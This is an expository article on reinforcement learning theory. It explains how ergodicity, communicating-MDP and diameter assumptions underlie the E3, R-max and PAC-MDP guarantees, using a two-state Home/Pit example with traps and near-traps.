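# Ergodicity and diameter assumptions behind PAC-MDP and regret guarantees in reinforcement learning

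## States, policies and what it means to be able to return

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error, taking actions in an environment to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The agent doesn't know at first how the environment works, so it has to explore, which sometimes means taking actions that turn out badly. Since the late 1990s, theorists have proved that certain algorithms explore efficiently, meaning that they lose only a limited amount of reward before they act almost as well as an agent that knew the environment from the start.

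Most of these proofs assume that the agent can get back from wherever its exploration takes it. Fruit (2019), in *Exploration–exploitation dilemma in Reinforcement Learning under various form of prior knowledge*, calls the assumption that a path always exists between any two regions "very common although not very realistic". Versions of this assumption go by names such as "ergodic", "communicating" and "finite diameter". These terms are not all equivalent, and how much of a guarantee still holds when the assumption fails depends on which one the proof used.

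### A world with two states

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states and, in each state, a set of actions. When the agent takes action a in state s, it receives a reward with mean r(s, a) and moves to a next state s' with probability p(s'|s, a). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Here we assume finitely many states and actions, and rewards between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy uses the same rule at every step and depends only on the current state, though it may choose actions at random.

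A two-state example shows most of the difficulty. At Home the agent has two actions. "Safe" gives a reward of 0.5 and keeps the agent at Home, while "risky" gives a reward of 0 and moves it to Pit. In Pit every action gives a reward of 0, and on each step the agent returns to Home with probability *e* and otherwise stays in Pit.

An agent that knew all this would always choose the safe action. Until a learner has tried the risky action, it can't rule out that the action leads somewhere that gives a reward of 1 on every step, and without outside help it can find out only by trying it.

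### Gain, bias and regret

Total reward over an endless run is usually infinite, so comparing policies requires another measure. One is discounted reward, which multiplies the reward t steps ahead by γ^t, for some discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and sums the results. As Fruit explains, this equals the expected undiscounted total in a process that stops with probability 1 − γ at each step, so a discounting agent in effect looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead.

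The other measure is the long-run average reward per step, called the gain of a policy. Playing safe at Home has gain 0.5, which is optimal because no reward in this MDP exceeds 0.5. The optimal gain from Pit is also 0.5, provided *e* is above zero. The agent waits 1/*e* steps on average, then collects 0.5 per step forever, and a finite wait does not change the long-run average. Kearns and Singh (2002) point out in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* that under averaging a learner can recover from its "youthful mistakes", while under discounting early losses weigh most and remain in the total.

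The bias measures the temporary differences in reward that the gain, as a long-run average, leaves out. The bias of a state is the expected total of reward minus gain over the whole run from that state (averaged suitably if the total keeps oscillating). Under the safe policy, Home has bias 0 because the reward at every step equals the gain. From Pit, the agent receives 0.5 less than the gain on each of an expected 1/*e* steps, so Pit has bias −0.5/*e*. The span is the largest bias minus the smallest, here 0.5/*e*, which is the expected total reward lost by starting in Pit rather than at Home.

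The same number comes out of the Bellman optimality equation, which ties the optimal gain g to a bias function h whenever the optimal gain is the same in every state:

g + h(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + Σ p(s'|s, a) h(s') ]

In Pit this reads 0.5 + h(Pit) = *e*·h(Home) + (1 − *e*)·h(Pit), and so h(Home) − h(Pit) = 0.5/*e*.

Regret measures the reward an agent loses by having to learn. After T steps, it is T times the optimal gain minus the reward the agent collected. Trying risky once adds 0.5 to expected regret for the step itself and 0.5/*e* for the climb out, which totals 50.5 when *e* = 0.01. The benchmark is slightly unfair, because an agent that starts in Pit and plays perfectly still has an expected regret that approaches 0.5/*e*. Fruit shows that a perfect agent's expected regret never exceeds twice the largest absolute value of the optimal bias, however large T becomes, so this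 unfairness doesn't affect how fast regret grows.

### Every policy returns, or some policy returns

Under a fixed stationary policy, an MDP becomes a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities. Some states are transient, meaning that the chain eventually stops visiting them. The others fall into recurrent classes. A chain that enters a recurrent class never leaves it and visits each of its states infinitely often. Every finite chain has at least one recurrent class. Theorists classify MDPs by the structure of the chains produced by all the policies an agent might follow. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) describe this classification in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*.

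An MDP is recurrent if every stationary policy keeps visiting every state. This is the strongest condition of the family. For example, suppose an MDP has two rooms, and every action has at least a one in ten chance of moving the agent to the other room and otherwise leaves it in place. The agent will then visit both rooms again and again, whichever actions it chooses.

Now the agent can choose to "stay" or "cross" in each room, and both actions always work. This MDP is communicating, meaning that for every pair of states, some policy leads from the first to the second. The agent can always return to a room it has left, but it doesn't have to. The policy "stay, whichever room you are in" has two separate recurrent classes, one per room. One such policy is enough to make an MDP multichain, so this MDP is both communicating and multichain. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision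 Processes* (2025) gives an equivalent test, which is that an MDP is communicating if every policy that gives each action some positive probability keeps visiting every state forever. An agent that chose its actions uniformly at random would therefore eventually see every state, though this may take a very long time.

If every policy eventually brings the agent back to every state, exploration needs almost no planning, because even a bad policy takes the agent through the whole environment. If only some policies do, the agent has to learn the way back, possibly while it is in the state it needs to leave.

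An MDP is unichain if every stationary policy has a single recurrent class, plus perhaps some transient states. This makes each policy's long-run average reward independent of the starting state, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent can return to a state it has left. Kearns and Singh use an example with two states and one action, in which the first state leads to the second with a small probability and the agent never leaves the second. The only policy has a single recurrent class, so the MDP is unichain, but the agent can't return to the first state after leaving it.

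In a uniformly ergodic MDP, the probability distribution over states converges under every policy to a stationary distribution, one that further steps leave unchanged, and a single convergence rate holds for all policies. The first pair of rooms qualifies if the one-in-ten chance applies to staying as well as to moving. Many proofs also require every policy to keep visiting every state.

A weakly communicating MDP has one communicating set of states, and all its other states are transient under every policy. An example is the two rooms with stay and cross, plus an entrance hall whose door locks behind the agent. The rooms still communicate, and every policy leaves the hall for good. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, work with this class and note that the optimal gain in such an MDP is the same from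 every state.

Suppose instead that the hall has two one-way doors, leading to two rooms with no passage between them. The agent can't undo its choice of door, so if one room gives a higher average reward, the optimal gain depends on which door it took. This MDP is multichain and not even weakly communicating. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes how an algorithm can split such an MDP into communicating pieces and transient states. This is useful when the transition structure is known, but much less so when the agent is still learning it.

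Recurrent MDPs are both unichain and communicating, and uniformly ergodic MDPs are unichain. All unichain and all communicating MDPs are weakly communicating, and any MDP that is not weakly communicating is multichain. Dewanto and Gallagher warn that authors also use "multichain" loosely, to mean a general MDP with no assumptions.

"Ergodic" is more confusing because papers use it in different senses. Kearns and Singh call a policy ergodic if it has a well-defined stationary distribution. They call an MDP unichain if all its policies are ergodic, and note that this doesn't imply that every policy visits every state. Auer, Jaksch and Ortner, in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, call an MDP ergodic if any policy reaches every state after enough steps, the property called recurrent above. Moldovan and Abbeel, writing on safe exploration in 2012, call an MDP ergodic if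 every state is reachable from every other by some suitable policy, which is the communicating condition. A reader who assumes the word means the same thing in each paper can confuse "every policy returns" with "some policy returns".

The Home and Pit MDP, with *e* strictly between 0 and 1, is communicating, unichain and uniformly ergodic in the sense that requires only convergence. It is not recurrent, because the safe policy never visits Pit. These classifications are the same for *e* = 0.5 and *e* = one in a billion, so an MDP's class shows whether the agent can return but not how long returning takes.

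### Diameter and mixing time

The diameter supplies the missing number. For each ordered pair of states, find the policy that gets from the first to the second in the fewest expected steps; the diameter D is the largest of these minimal travel times. In symbols,

D = max over (s, s') of min over policies π of E[steps from s to s' under π]

Auer and colleagues introduced the diameter, D, as a measure of how hard an MDP is to learn, and it is a factor in the regret bound they proved for their algorithm UCRL2. Getting from Home to Pit takes one step and getting back takes 1/*e* steps on average, so D = 1/*e*. In a finite MDP, the diameter is finite exactly when the MDP is communicating.

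The diameter does not depend on rewards. If the reward in Pit were 0.49 instead of 0, the diameter would still be 1/*e*, but the span would shrink from 0.5/*e* to 0.01/*e* and falling in would hardly matter. *Finding good policies in average-reward Markov Decision Processes without prior knowledge* (2024) notes that the optimal bias span is always smaller than the diameter. This is because an agent in the worst state can reach the best one in at most D expected steps and, with rewards between 0 and 1, loses at most 1 per step on the way.

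Mixing time, by contrast, is usually defined as the number of steps a policy needs, from any starting state, to bring the distribution over states within some tolerance of the stationary distribution. Kearns and Singh use a weaker version, the epsilon-return mixing time. It is the smallest number of steps after which the policy's expected average reward stays within epsilon of its long-run value, from every starting state. This can be much shorter, for example when a policy quickly settles into a set of states with equal rewards but takes a long time to spread evenly among them.

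When the safe policy starts in Pit, its expected total shortfall approaches 0.5/*e*. Averaged over T steps, the shortfall drops to epsilon once T is about 0.5/(*e* × epsilon). With *e* and epsilon both at 0.01, this takes about 5,000 steps in an MDP of diameter 100. Auer and colleagues note more generally that it is easy to construct MDPs whose epsilon-return mixing time is about D/epsilon, and they consider this an advantage of the diameter.

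Some theorems use the mixing time of one good policy, and others use the largest mixing time over all policies. A finite diameter doesn't guarantee that this largest mixing time is finite, or vice versa. The two rooms with stay and cross have diameter 1, but the largest mixing time is infinite because the policy that always stays remains in its starting room. In the one-action example of Kearns and Singh, the only policy mixes in finite time, but the diameter is infinite because no transition leads back to the first state.

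### When the way back closes

If *e* is zero, Pit becomes a trap, meaning a state or set of states that no policy can leave and whose best achievable long-run reward is below what the agent could have had before entering. The diameter is then infinite. The safe policy has two recurrent classes, Home and Pit, so the MDP is multichain. It also isn't weakly communicating, because the agent can't go from one state to the other and back, and neither state is transient under every policy.

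The table compares this case with three in which the agent can leave Pit. The last column gives the difference in discounted value between Home and Pit at γ = 0.99, which equals 0.5/(1 − γ + γ*e*).

| *e* | Optimal gain from Home | Optimal gain from Pit | Diameter | Span of optimal bias | Discounted value lost in Pit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 4.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 25.1 |
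| 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 500 | 45.5 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | infinite | 0 | 50 |

The span column shows zero because bias compares rewards with the gain of the agent's current state. The gain in Pit is also zero, so an agent there earns no less than the gain it is compared with. The loss therefore appears in the gain rather than the bias. *Efficient Bias-Span-Constrained Exploration-Exploitation in Reinforcement Learning* (Fruit, Pirotta and colleagues, 2018) has a toy example with the same feature, in which a policy that never leaves whichever of two states it starts in has gains of 1/2 and 1 and a bias of zero in both. A small span is therefore reassuring only if the gain is the same in every state.

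A newer notion of diameter behaves similarly. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) defines the diameter of a single policy using a set of states, one picked from each of the policy's recurrent classes. The diameter is the expected number of steps until the chain hits any state in the set, in the worst case over picks and starting states. It stays finite however many recurrent classes the policy has. For the safe policy it grows like 1/*e* as *e* shrinks, then drops to its minimum at *e* = 0, because an agent in Pit is then already in a recurrent class. This definition is suitable for bounding the span of the bias, but it does not measure whether the agent can return.

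Regret, by contrast, includes all the reward lost to the trap. An agent that started at Home and falls in with T steps left loses 0.5 on each remaining step, so its regret grows in proportion to T. Under the PAC-MDP criterion, the same agent makes no further mistakes, because it is compared with the best anyone could do from its current state.

In the row for *e* = 0.001, an agent that falls into Pit with 1,000 steps left loses on average about 316 of the 500 points it would have collected at Home. Yet this Pit is harmless by the long-run average, and a theorem that requires only a finite diameter applies to it. Pit is then a near-trap, a state the agent can leave, but only after so long that it loses almost as much reward as it would in a trap. The discounted losses are also close, at 45.5 for the near-trap and 50 for the trap. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, discounting limits the loss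 from any mistake to at most 1/(1 − γ).

Weakly communicating MDPs are often used as a relaxed, more realistic setting. Their diameter can be infinite, but they can't contain a trap. Suppose such an MDP had a set of states that no policy could leave. An agent inside would visit at least one of those states infinitely often, so that state isn't transient under every policy and must belong to the communicating set. From there, some policy reaches every other state of the communicating set, so the closed set must contain them all. The agent therefore keeps access to every state in which it could have spent its long run. It can lose only a finite amount of reward on the way in, for example by leaving too early some transient states that give a reward of 1 per step for a while.

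## E3 and R-max, the first polynomial-time guarantees (1994 to 2002)

Until the late 1990s, most convergence proofs in reinforcement learning assumed an agent with unlimited time. The best-known example is Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989. It estimates the long-run value of each action in each state and updates these estimates with experience. The estimates converge to the optimal values if the agent visits every state infinitely often. Other algorithms of the period estimate the transition probabilities and plan with them, and their proofs also require endless exploration. Kearns and Singh review this work and object that none of it bounds the number of steps an agent needs before it performs well.

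The condition also implicitly rules out traps. In the Home and Pit example with *e* = 0, an agent that enters Pit can never return to Home. No run visits both states infinitely often, so the convergence theorem does not apply to this environment.

### A reset button

Finite-time results did exist for easier versions of the problem. Koenig and Simmons analysed exploration in deterministic MDPs in 1993, according to the timeline *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis*. Fiechter's *Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (1994) allowed random transitions, but it assumed that every sequence of experiments starts in one fixed initial state and that the learner has a "reset" operation, which ends the current sequence and starts a new one.

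Fiechter took his criterion from Valiant's theory of learning from examples, known as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must output a policy whose discounted value from the initial state is within ε of the best possible. His algorithm does this in time polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, 1/ε, 1/δ, 1/(1 − γ) and the largest reward.

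The reset button has the same effect as an assumption about recoverability. It amounts to adding an action to every state that leads straight back to the start, so the learner can get back from any state it can reach. With *e* = 0, Fiechter's learner can take the risky action, observe Pit, and press the button to return to Home. Once it has gathered enough data, it outputs the safe policy. Its visits to Pit take time but don't affect its score, because the criterion evaluates only the final policy. This criterion suits an agent training in a simulator, but not one that has to live with the results of its exploration. *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (2016) lists access to a reset action and reachability of the state space among the extra assumptions that theorists have used to get such guarantees.

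Kearns and Singh wanted a result for an agent that has no reset button and follows one unbroken path through the environment. Strehl and Littman (2005), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Model-Based Interval Estimation*, explain how this is possible. In any long enough run, the agent must visit some state repeatedly, and the analysis can treat that state as the starting point after the fact. However, no one can choose which state it is. In Home and Pit with *e* = 0, an agent that explores will end up repeatedly visiting Pit.

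### How E3 explores

Kearns and Singh presented their algorithm, Explicit Explore or Exploit (E3), at a conference in 1998 and published the full account in 2002. The agent starts with no information about the transitions and builds a model from experience, one state at a time.

When the E3 agent reaches a state it doesn't yet know well, it takes the action it has tried least often there, which Kearns and Singh call balanced wandering. It records the rewards and the states that follow. A state counts as known once the agent has tried every action enough times that the recorded frequencies are very probably close to the true probabilities. The number of tries required grows with the fourth power of N × T × G/epsilon, where N is the number of states, T is the length of the agent's plans and G is the largest return a plan can have. Kearns and Singh say they made no serious attempt to reduce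 this large number, because they needed only a polynomial.

Balanced wandering takes only a limited number of steps from each state before that state becomes known, so with N states it takes at most N times that limit in total.

Once the agent is in a known state, it plans using a reduced MDP made up of the known states and one extra state. Every transition out of the known states leads to the extra state, which gives no reward and which the agent can't leave. The agent has only estimates of this reduced MDP, but Kearns and Singh show in their Simulation Lemma that good enough estimates give nearly the right T-step return for the policies it needs to evaluate.

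The central step of the proof is the Explore or Exploit Lemma. Take an agent in a known state i, and let U*(i, T) be the best average reward that any policy could achieve over the next T steps in the real environment. For any shortfall α, at least one of two things is true:

- some policy earns at least U*(i, T) − α over T steps in the reduced MDP, where leaving the known states earns nothing; or
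- some policy has a probability of at least α/G of reaching an unknown state within T steps.

The proof starts with the policy that is best over T steps in the real environment. The paths it might take either stay among known states or leave them. If the policy's return is more than α lower in the reduced MDP, the lost reward must come from paths that leave. Each path's return is at most G, so these paths must have a combined probability of at least α/G. With rewards between 0 and 1 and averaged returns, G is at most 1, so a shortfall of 0.05 means at least a 5% chance of reaching an unknown state.

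The agent can compute both policies without acting in the environment. It plans with the estimated rewards to find the exploitation policy, and finds the exploration policy by planning in a copy of the model where the extra state gives the maximum reward and the known states give none, so the best policy is the one most likely to leave the known states. The agent then follows one of the two policies for T steps, stopping early to wander if it reaches an unknown state.

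The first version of E3 must be given the optimal return in advance to choose between the plans. The second version avoids this by computing the exploration plan first and carrying it out whenever the chance of reaching an unknown state is above the lemma's threshold. If the chance is below the threshold, the lemma guarantees that the exploitation plan is nearly optimal. Kearns and Singh acknowledge that this agent explores everything it can reach in a reasonable time before it exploits anything. As a more practical alternative, they suggest exploring with a probability that shrinks over time, for example as 1/t.

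None of these variants helps at Home when *e* = 0. Home starts out unknown, so the agent wanders there, choosing the action it has tried least, and takes the risky action by its second step at the latest. Giving it the optimal value of Home beforehand would make no difference, because E3 uses that value only in known states and this agent leaves Home permanently, long before Home becomes known.

The proof doesn't break down at this point, which I think is easy to miss in a first reading of the algorithm.

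The Explore or Exploit Lemma holds in any MDP and from any state. After the agent falls into Pit, it wanders there until Pit becomes known. It then has no chance of reaching an unknown state, so the lemma implies that it can exploit almost optimally, which in Pit means earning no reward. Kearns and Singh need the agent to have a way back because of the standard against which they measure its reward, not because the learning argument requires one.

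### What E3 has to match

For average reward, that standard depends on how quickly a policy's average reward approaches its long-run value. Kearns and Singh illustrate this with a two-state, one-action example. The first state gives no reward, and the second, which the agent never leaves, gives a large reward R on every step, so the long-run average is R. But if the agent moves to the second state with probability Δ per step, it needs about 1/Δ steps to get there, and no learner could reach an average near R much sooner.

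The same problem makes "the optimal policy" ambiguous over a finite run. One policy may lead to a distant high-reward state, while another collects modest rewards nearby and is ahead for the first thousand steps. Kearns and Singh therefore compare the agent only with policies whose epsilon-return mixing time is at most T, meaning that their average reward settles within T steps from every starting state.

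By the average-reward half of their main theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, the average reward that E3 collects comes within epsilon of the best gain among those policies after a number of steps polynomial in 1/epsilon, 1/δ, N, T and the maximum reward. The agent doesn't need to know T. It can run the algorithm with T = 1, then T = 2 and so on, and keep going long enough for later rewards to outweigh the poor early runs.

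The definition of mixing time assumes recoverability through the words "from every starting state". The lemma compares the agent's performance with the best it could do over T steps from its current state, while the theorem compares it with a long-run gain. To derive the theorem from the lemma, the proof needs a good policy that earns close to its gain within T steps, even from the worst state the agent might have reached. Kearns and Singh write the proof for unichain MDPs, in which a policy's gain is the same from every starting state, so no mistake can lower the gain that is still available. The reward lost to exploration is then limited, and the agent can make up for it over enough later steps.

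A near-trap satisfies the assumption, but it weakens the guarantee. With *e* = 0.001 and epsilon at 0.01, the safe policy has a mixing time of about 50,000 steps. For any smaller T, E3 is compared only with the stationary deterministic policy that takes the risky action every time it gets home, and that policy has zero gain. The theorem therefore doesn't require E3 to earn any reward until T reaches about 50,000, and the number of steps in the theorem is a polynomial with a high power of T.

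When *e* = 0 the MDP is multichain and the theorem as first stated doesn't apply. Section 7 of the 2002 paper deals with this case in two ways, both of which change the comparison and leave the algorithm alone. The first asks only that, after polynomially many steps, the agent should be in some state from which it has a nearly optimal policy for that state. The second keeps a fixed benchmark but scores each policy by its lowest long-run average over all starting states. The agent then has to match

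max over π of [ min over i of U(π, i) ]

where U(π, i) is the long-run average reward of policy π from state i, and π ranges over policies that settle to within epsilon of that average within T steps. With these definitions, Kearns and Singh state, the average-reward results extend to arbitrary MDPs.

They do, but the guarantee becomes very weak. If an MDP contains a trap, every policy's lowest average reward across starting states is at most the best average available inside the trap. In Home and Pit with *e* = 0, the benchmark is zero, so an agent that collects no reward meets it. The same problem arises even when the agent can't reach the trap, because the minimum is taken over all states. If Home has only the safe action and we add a separate zero-reward trap that can't be reached from Home, an agent in Home earns 0.5 on every step, but the benchmark is still zero.

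Discounting creates a similar problem because later rewards can't make up for "youthful mistakes", which often come from hazardous exploration (Castronovo, Maes and colleagues, 2012). The discounted half of the theorem therefore doesn't count these losses. E3 stops in some state i and returns i and a policy (MIT OpenCourseWare, *Lecture Note 9*). It does so after a polynomial number of steps, and the policy's discounted value from i is within epsilon of the best possible from i.

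The discounted half of the guarantee holds unchanged for multichain MDPs because it applies only to the policy's value from the state where the agent halts, even if the agent can no longer reach better states. An agent that halts in Pit with *e* = 0 succeeds, since its policy is worth exactly as much as the best policy there. Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, noted that the discounted guarantee concerns only this single state, and replaced it with a limit on the number of steps at which the agent acts suboptimally, still judged from the state it is in at each step.

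### R-max plans with one optimistic model

E3 needs two plans and a rule for choosing between them, while Brafman and Tennenholtz's *R-max* (2002) needs only one plan. They wanted a single plan because they were working on stochastic games, in which an opponent's moves also affect what happens next. An agent in such a game can't simply decide to explore, because the opponent may be able to keep it away from unknown states. An MDP is the special case in which the opponent has only one move, so the algorithm works there unchanged.

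The R-max agent always has a complete model of its environment. In the initial model, every action in every state gives the maximum reward, Rmax, and leads to a fictitious state where the agent collects Rmax forever. The first time the agent tries an action in a state, it replaces the assumed reward with the observed one. After K₁ tries in that state, the action counts as known, and the agent replaces the assumed transition with the frequencies it has observed. The agent repeatedly computes the best T-step plan for its current model and follows it for T steps, or until another action becomes known.

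The R-max agent explores without an explicit decision to do so. Its model assumes that any action it hasn't tried enough leads to a state that gives the maximum reward forever, so an optimal plan in the model tries such actions unless the known alternatives are just as good. This is optimism in the face of uncertainty, which means acting as if the best environment consistent with the data were the true one. Researchers had used the idea as a heuristic for years, and Brafman and Tennenholtz present their proof as its first formal justification.

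Brafman and Tennenholtz's lemma for R-max is similar to the one for E3. The model's rewards are at least as high as the real ones, so the best plan in the model has a predicted reward at least as high as that of the best plan in reality. The model and the real environment differ only on paths that include an action the agent hasn't tried often enough. If the agent has probability p of trying such an action within T steps, its real average reward can fall short of the model's prediction by at most p × Rmax. Either p is large and the agent is learning quickly, or p is small and its reward is close to optimal. Brafman and Tennenholtz call this an implicit version of explore or exploit, because the agent may not know which of the two it is doing. Their theorem gives an expected average reward within 2ε of the benchmark, in a number of steps polynomial in the number of states and actions, T, 1/ε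 and 1/δ.

The benchmark is again the value of a policy from its worst starting state. Brafman and Tennenholtz anticipate the objection that this makes the task too easy, and answer it with an example that is essentially Home and Pit. Suppose that in the first state one action is right and any other leads to a state of very low value. A learner with no prior knowledge can't tell which action is right without trying the others. It can learn good behaviour only in states it visits many times. Brafman and Tennenholtz conclude that the minimum over starting states is "the only reasonable choice".

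The argument is convincing for the first state, since a learner with no information can't be expected to avoid a trap it has no means of recognising. But it doesn't show that the minimum is the only suitable benchmark. Comparing the agent with the best it could do from the states it keeps visiting would respect the same limits on what it can learn, and would still set a meaningful standard when the agent never enters the worst state in the MDP. Kearns and Singh's first option for multichain MDPs is a partial step in this direction.

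Brafman and Tennenholtz say it probably makes sense to restrict attention to states from which it is "not too hard" to get to any other, a condition they attribute to Kearns and Singh under the name of ergodicity. Their formal version is irreducibility, in which every state is reachable from every other under any fixed choice of stationary strategies. This is stronger than the informal condition, which requires only that some policy can get from one state to another, and stronger than the unichain condition in the 2002 account of E3. R-max doesn't require irreducibility, but Brafman and Tennenholtz believe their results are "primarily interesting" for environments that have it.

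The table below applies these guarantees to an agent that starts at Home, with ε = 0.01 and, in the discounted cases, γ = 0.99.

| Guarantee | What the agent has to match | *e* = 0.01 | *e* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiechter, with resets | best discounted value from the start | 50 | 50 |
| Kearns and Singh, discounted | best discounted value from the state where E3 halts | 50 at Home, 24.9 in Pit | 0 |
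| Kearns and Singh, average reward, unichain | best gain among policies that mix within T | 0.5, once T is about 5,000 | does not apply |
| Kearns and Singh, multichain, first option | best gain from the state the agent ends up in | 0.5 | 0 |
| Kearns and Singh, multichain, second option, and Brafman and Tennenholtz | best gain from a policy's worst start | 0.5, once T is about 5,000 | 0 |

### R-max at Home and in Pit

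Suppose Rmax is 1 and the agent starts at Home with *e* = 0.01. At first both actions look perfect. If the agent takes the safe action, it receives 0.5. The next time it plans, the safe action looks slightly worse than the risky one, for which it still assumes a reward of 1. So it takes the risky action, receives 0 and lands in Pit.

In Pit, the agent tries each action K₁ times, or as many times as it can before it gets out by chance. Back at Home, it has seen the immediate rewards of both actions there, but its model still has both leading to the fictitious state. It prefers the safe action until it has tried it K₁ times. The model then predicts 0.5 per step for the safe action, and for the risky action a single step with zero reward followed by 1 per step forever. The agent therefore takes the risky action unless its current plan has only a step or two left. It gets out of Pit after about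 100 steps and takes the risky action again, because one trip doesn't change the transition in the model. After K₁ trips, the model is updated to show where the risky action leads, and the agent chooses the safe action from then on.

Each trip loses the agent 50.5 points of expected reward, as calculated in the previous section. With K₁ = 10 the total is 505 points, or about 5,000 if *e* = 0.001. Ten tries is a very small sample, however. An agent that tries an action in Pit ten times at *e* = 0.01 has about a 90% chance of never seeing it lead home, and will then model a near-trap as a trap. This is harmless here because every action in Pit is equally good, but it would matter if only one of them led out.

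The value of K₁ in the proof is far larger. Its main term is (4 × N × T × Rmax/epsilon)³. With two states, an epsilon of 0.01 and a mixing time of 5,000, this term is 6.4 × 10¹⁹ trips into Pit, which would take roughly 200,000 years at a billion steps per second. Brafman and Tennenholtz acknowledge that in realistic environments a polynomial in these quantities is "not likely to be a useful practical guarantee".

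With *e* = 0 the run is much shorter. The agent takes the risky action no later than when its first T-step plan ends, and it never leaves Pit. After it tries each action there K₁ times, its model correctly predicts that all of them lead back to Pit with no reward. Its model of Home doesn't change after that single trip, so it still predicts that the risky action leads to a reward of 1 on every step. The agent earns no reward from then on, and the theorem's benchmark is also zero.

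## The PAC-MDP criterion and the agent that has already fallen into a trap (2003 to 2012)

The criterion with which Kakade replaced the E3 guarantee covers the agent's whole run. At each step t, take the state s_t that the agent has reached, and everything the algorithm will do from then on, including any exploring it still has to do. Let V_alg(t) be the expected discounted reward of this behaviour, and V*(s_t) the best discounted value that any policy could achieve from the same state. The step is an error if

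V_alg(t) < V*(s_t) − ε

An algorithm's sample complexity of exploration is the number of errors it makes over an endless run. An algorithm is PAC-MDP if, in every finite MDP and with probability at least 1 − δ, this number stays below a polynomial in the number of states N, the number of actions A, 1/ε, 1/δ and 1/(1 − γ).

Strehl, Li and Littman (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, compare the PAC-MDP criterion with the mistake-bound model of learning, which limits how many of a learner's predictions can be wrong. They note that the criterion doesn't restrict when the agent acts badly or "how poorly it acts on those timesteps". Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, say the freedom about timing is unavoidable because an agent may take arbitrarily long to reach some part of the environment, and it will make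 mistakes there when it does. The agent also doesn't have to know when it has stopped making errors, so it doesn't need the separate exploration and exploitation plans of E3.

### A general theorem

Strehl and colleagues prove a theorem for any algorithm that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted value of each action in each state and always takes the action with the highest estimate.

At each step, the proof divides the state-action pairs into known and unknown ones and defines an imaginary MDP that matches the real one on the known pairs. This MDP is similar to E3's reduced MDP, except that an agent that tries an unknown pair collects a constant reward forever, with a discounted total equal to the algorithm's current value estimate for that pair.

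The theorem has three conditions, which must all hold with probability at least 1 − δ:

- Optimism: in every state, the highest estimate is at least V*(s) − ε.
- Accuracy: in every state, the highest estimate is at most ε above what the agent's current policy would earn in the imaginary MDP.
- Bounded learning: the number of times the algorithm changes an estimate, plus the number of times the agent tries an unknown pair, is at most some number ζ.

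Then, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the agent is within 4ε of optimal on all but about Vmax × ζ / (ε(1 − γ)) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here Vmax is an upper bound on the estimates, and it can always be chosen to be at most 1/(1 − γ) when rewards are between 0 and 1.

The proof looks H steps ahead, with H = ln(1/(ε(1 − γ)))/(1 − γ), because rewards after that add at most ε to the discounted total. Let p be the probability that, within those H steps, the algorithm changes an estimate or the agent tries an unknown pair. If neither happens, the agent behaves exactly as it would in the imaginary MDP, so the difference between the two MDPs costs at most 2Vmax × p. Accuracy and optimism then give the next two lines:

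V_alg(t) ≥ (value of the current policy in the imaginary MDP) − ε − 2Vmax × p

≥ (highest estimate in s_t) − 2ε − 2Vmax × p

≥ V*(s_t) − 3ε − 2Vmax × p

If the probability p of a learning event in the next H steps is below ε/(2Vmax), the agent is within 4ε of optimal. Only ζ learning events can ever happen, so with high probability p is at or above this threshold for only about ζ × H × Vmax/ε steps. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, H is about 460 steps and the threshold is half a percent.

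In R-max, a state-action pair becomes known after m tries, and optimism is built into the model. An accurate model requires m on the order of N/(ε²(1 − γ)⁴). The agent can try each of the N × A pairs at most m times before it becomes known, so ζ is about N × A × m. Multiplying ζ by Vmax/(ε(1 − γ)) gives a bound of N²A/(ε³(1 − γ)⁶).

### Why the proof doesn't need a way back

This argument doesn't require the MDP to be communicating, because each line of the chain concerns the agent's current state. The limit on learning events holds even if the agent never returns to the pairs it hasn't learned, and any it can't reach add nothing to p. A trap therefore helps the agent meet the bound by removing opportunities to make errors.

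Strehl and colleagues consider it an advantage that their bounds don't depend on the mixing time or the diameter, which may be hard to determine in advance. The timeline *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis* credits Kakade's thesis with removing the mixing-time assumption.

States that the agent can't leave can bias estimates of transition probabilities. Strehl and Littman give an example with three states and one action. State 1 leads to state 2, state 2 leads to state 1 or state 3 with equal probability, and state 3 leads only to itself. Suppose we wait until the agent has left state 2 exactly m times and then estimate the probability that it goes to state 1. The agent must have gone to state 1 the first m − 1 times, so the estimate is either 1 or (m − 1)/m, although the true probability is 1/2.

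The samples are misleading because we have them only if the agent avoided state 3. But the agent rarely avoids it for long. With m = 10, the chance of getting all ten samples is 1 in 512. Strehl and Littman prove that, in general, an agent is no more likely to observe a particular sequence of m outcomes than it would be with m independent draws. Standard bounds on the probability of misleading samples therefore still apply.

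Szita and Szepesvári (2010), in *Model-based reinforcement learning with nearly tight exploration complexity bounds*, found a related gap in earlier proofs. Previous versions of a central lemma, including one in Kakade's thesis, did not cover the case where the agent never visits a state-action pair again. They say it is incorrect to apply those versions unless every policy has at least some fixed probability of visiting each state, which is close to the recurrence condition the theorems were meant to avoid. Their own lemma fills in any missing observations using the true probabilities, which the proof can use even though the algorithm doesn't know them.

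### Upper and lower bounds

Delayed Q-learning satisfies the same criterion without building a model of the environment. After trying a state-action pair m times, it averages the sampled values, adds a small bonus, and adopts the result only if it is lower than the old estimate by a minimum amount. Since estimates start high and only go down, the number of changes is limited.

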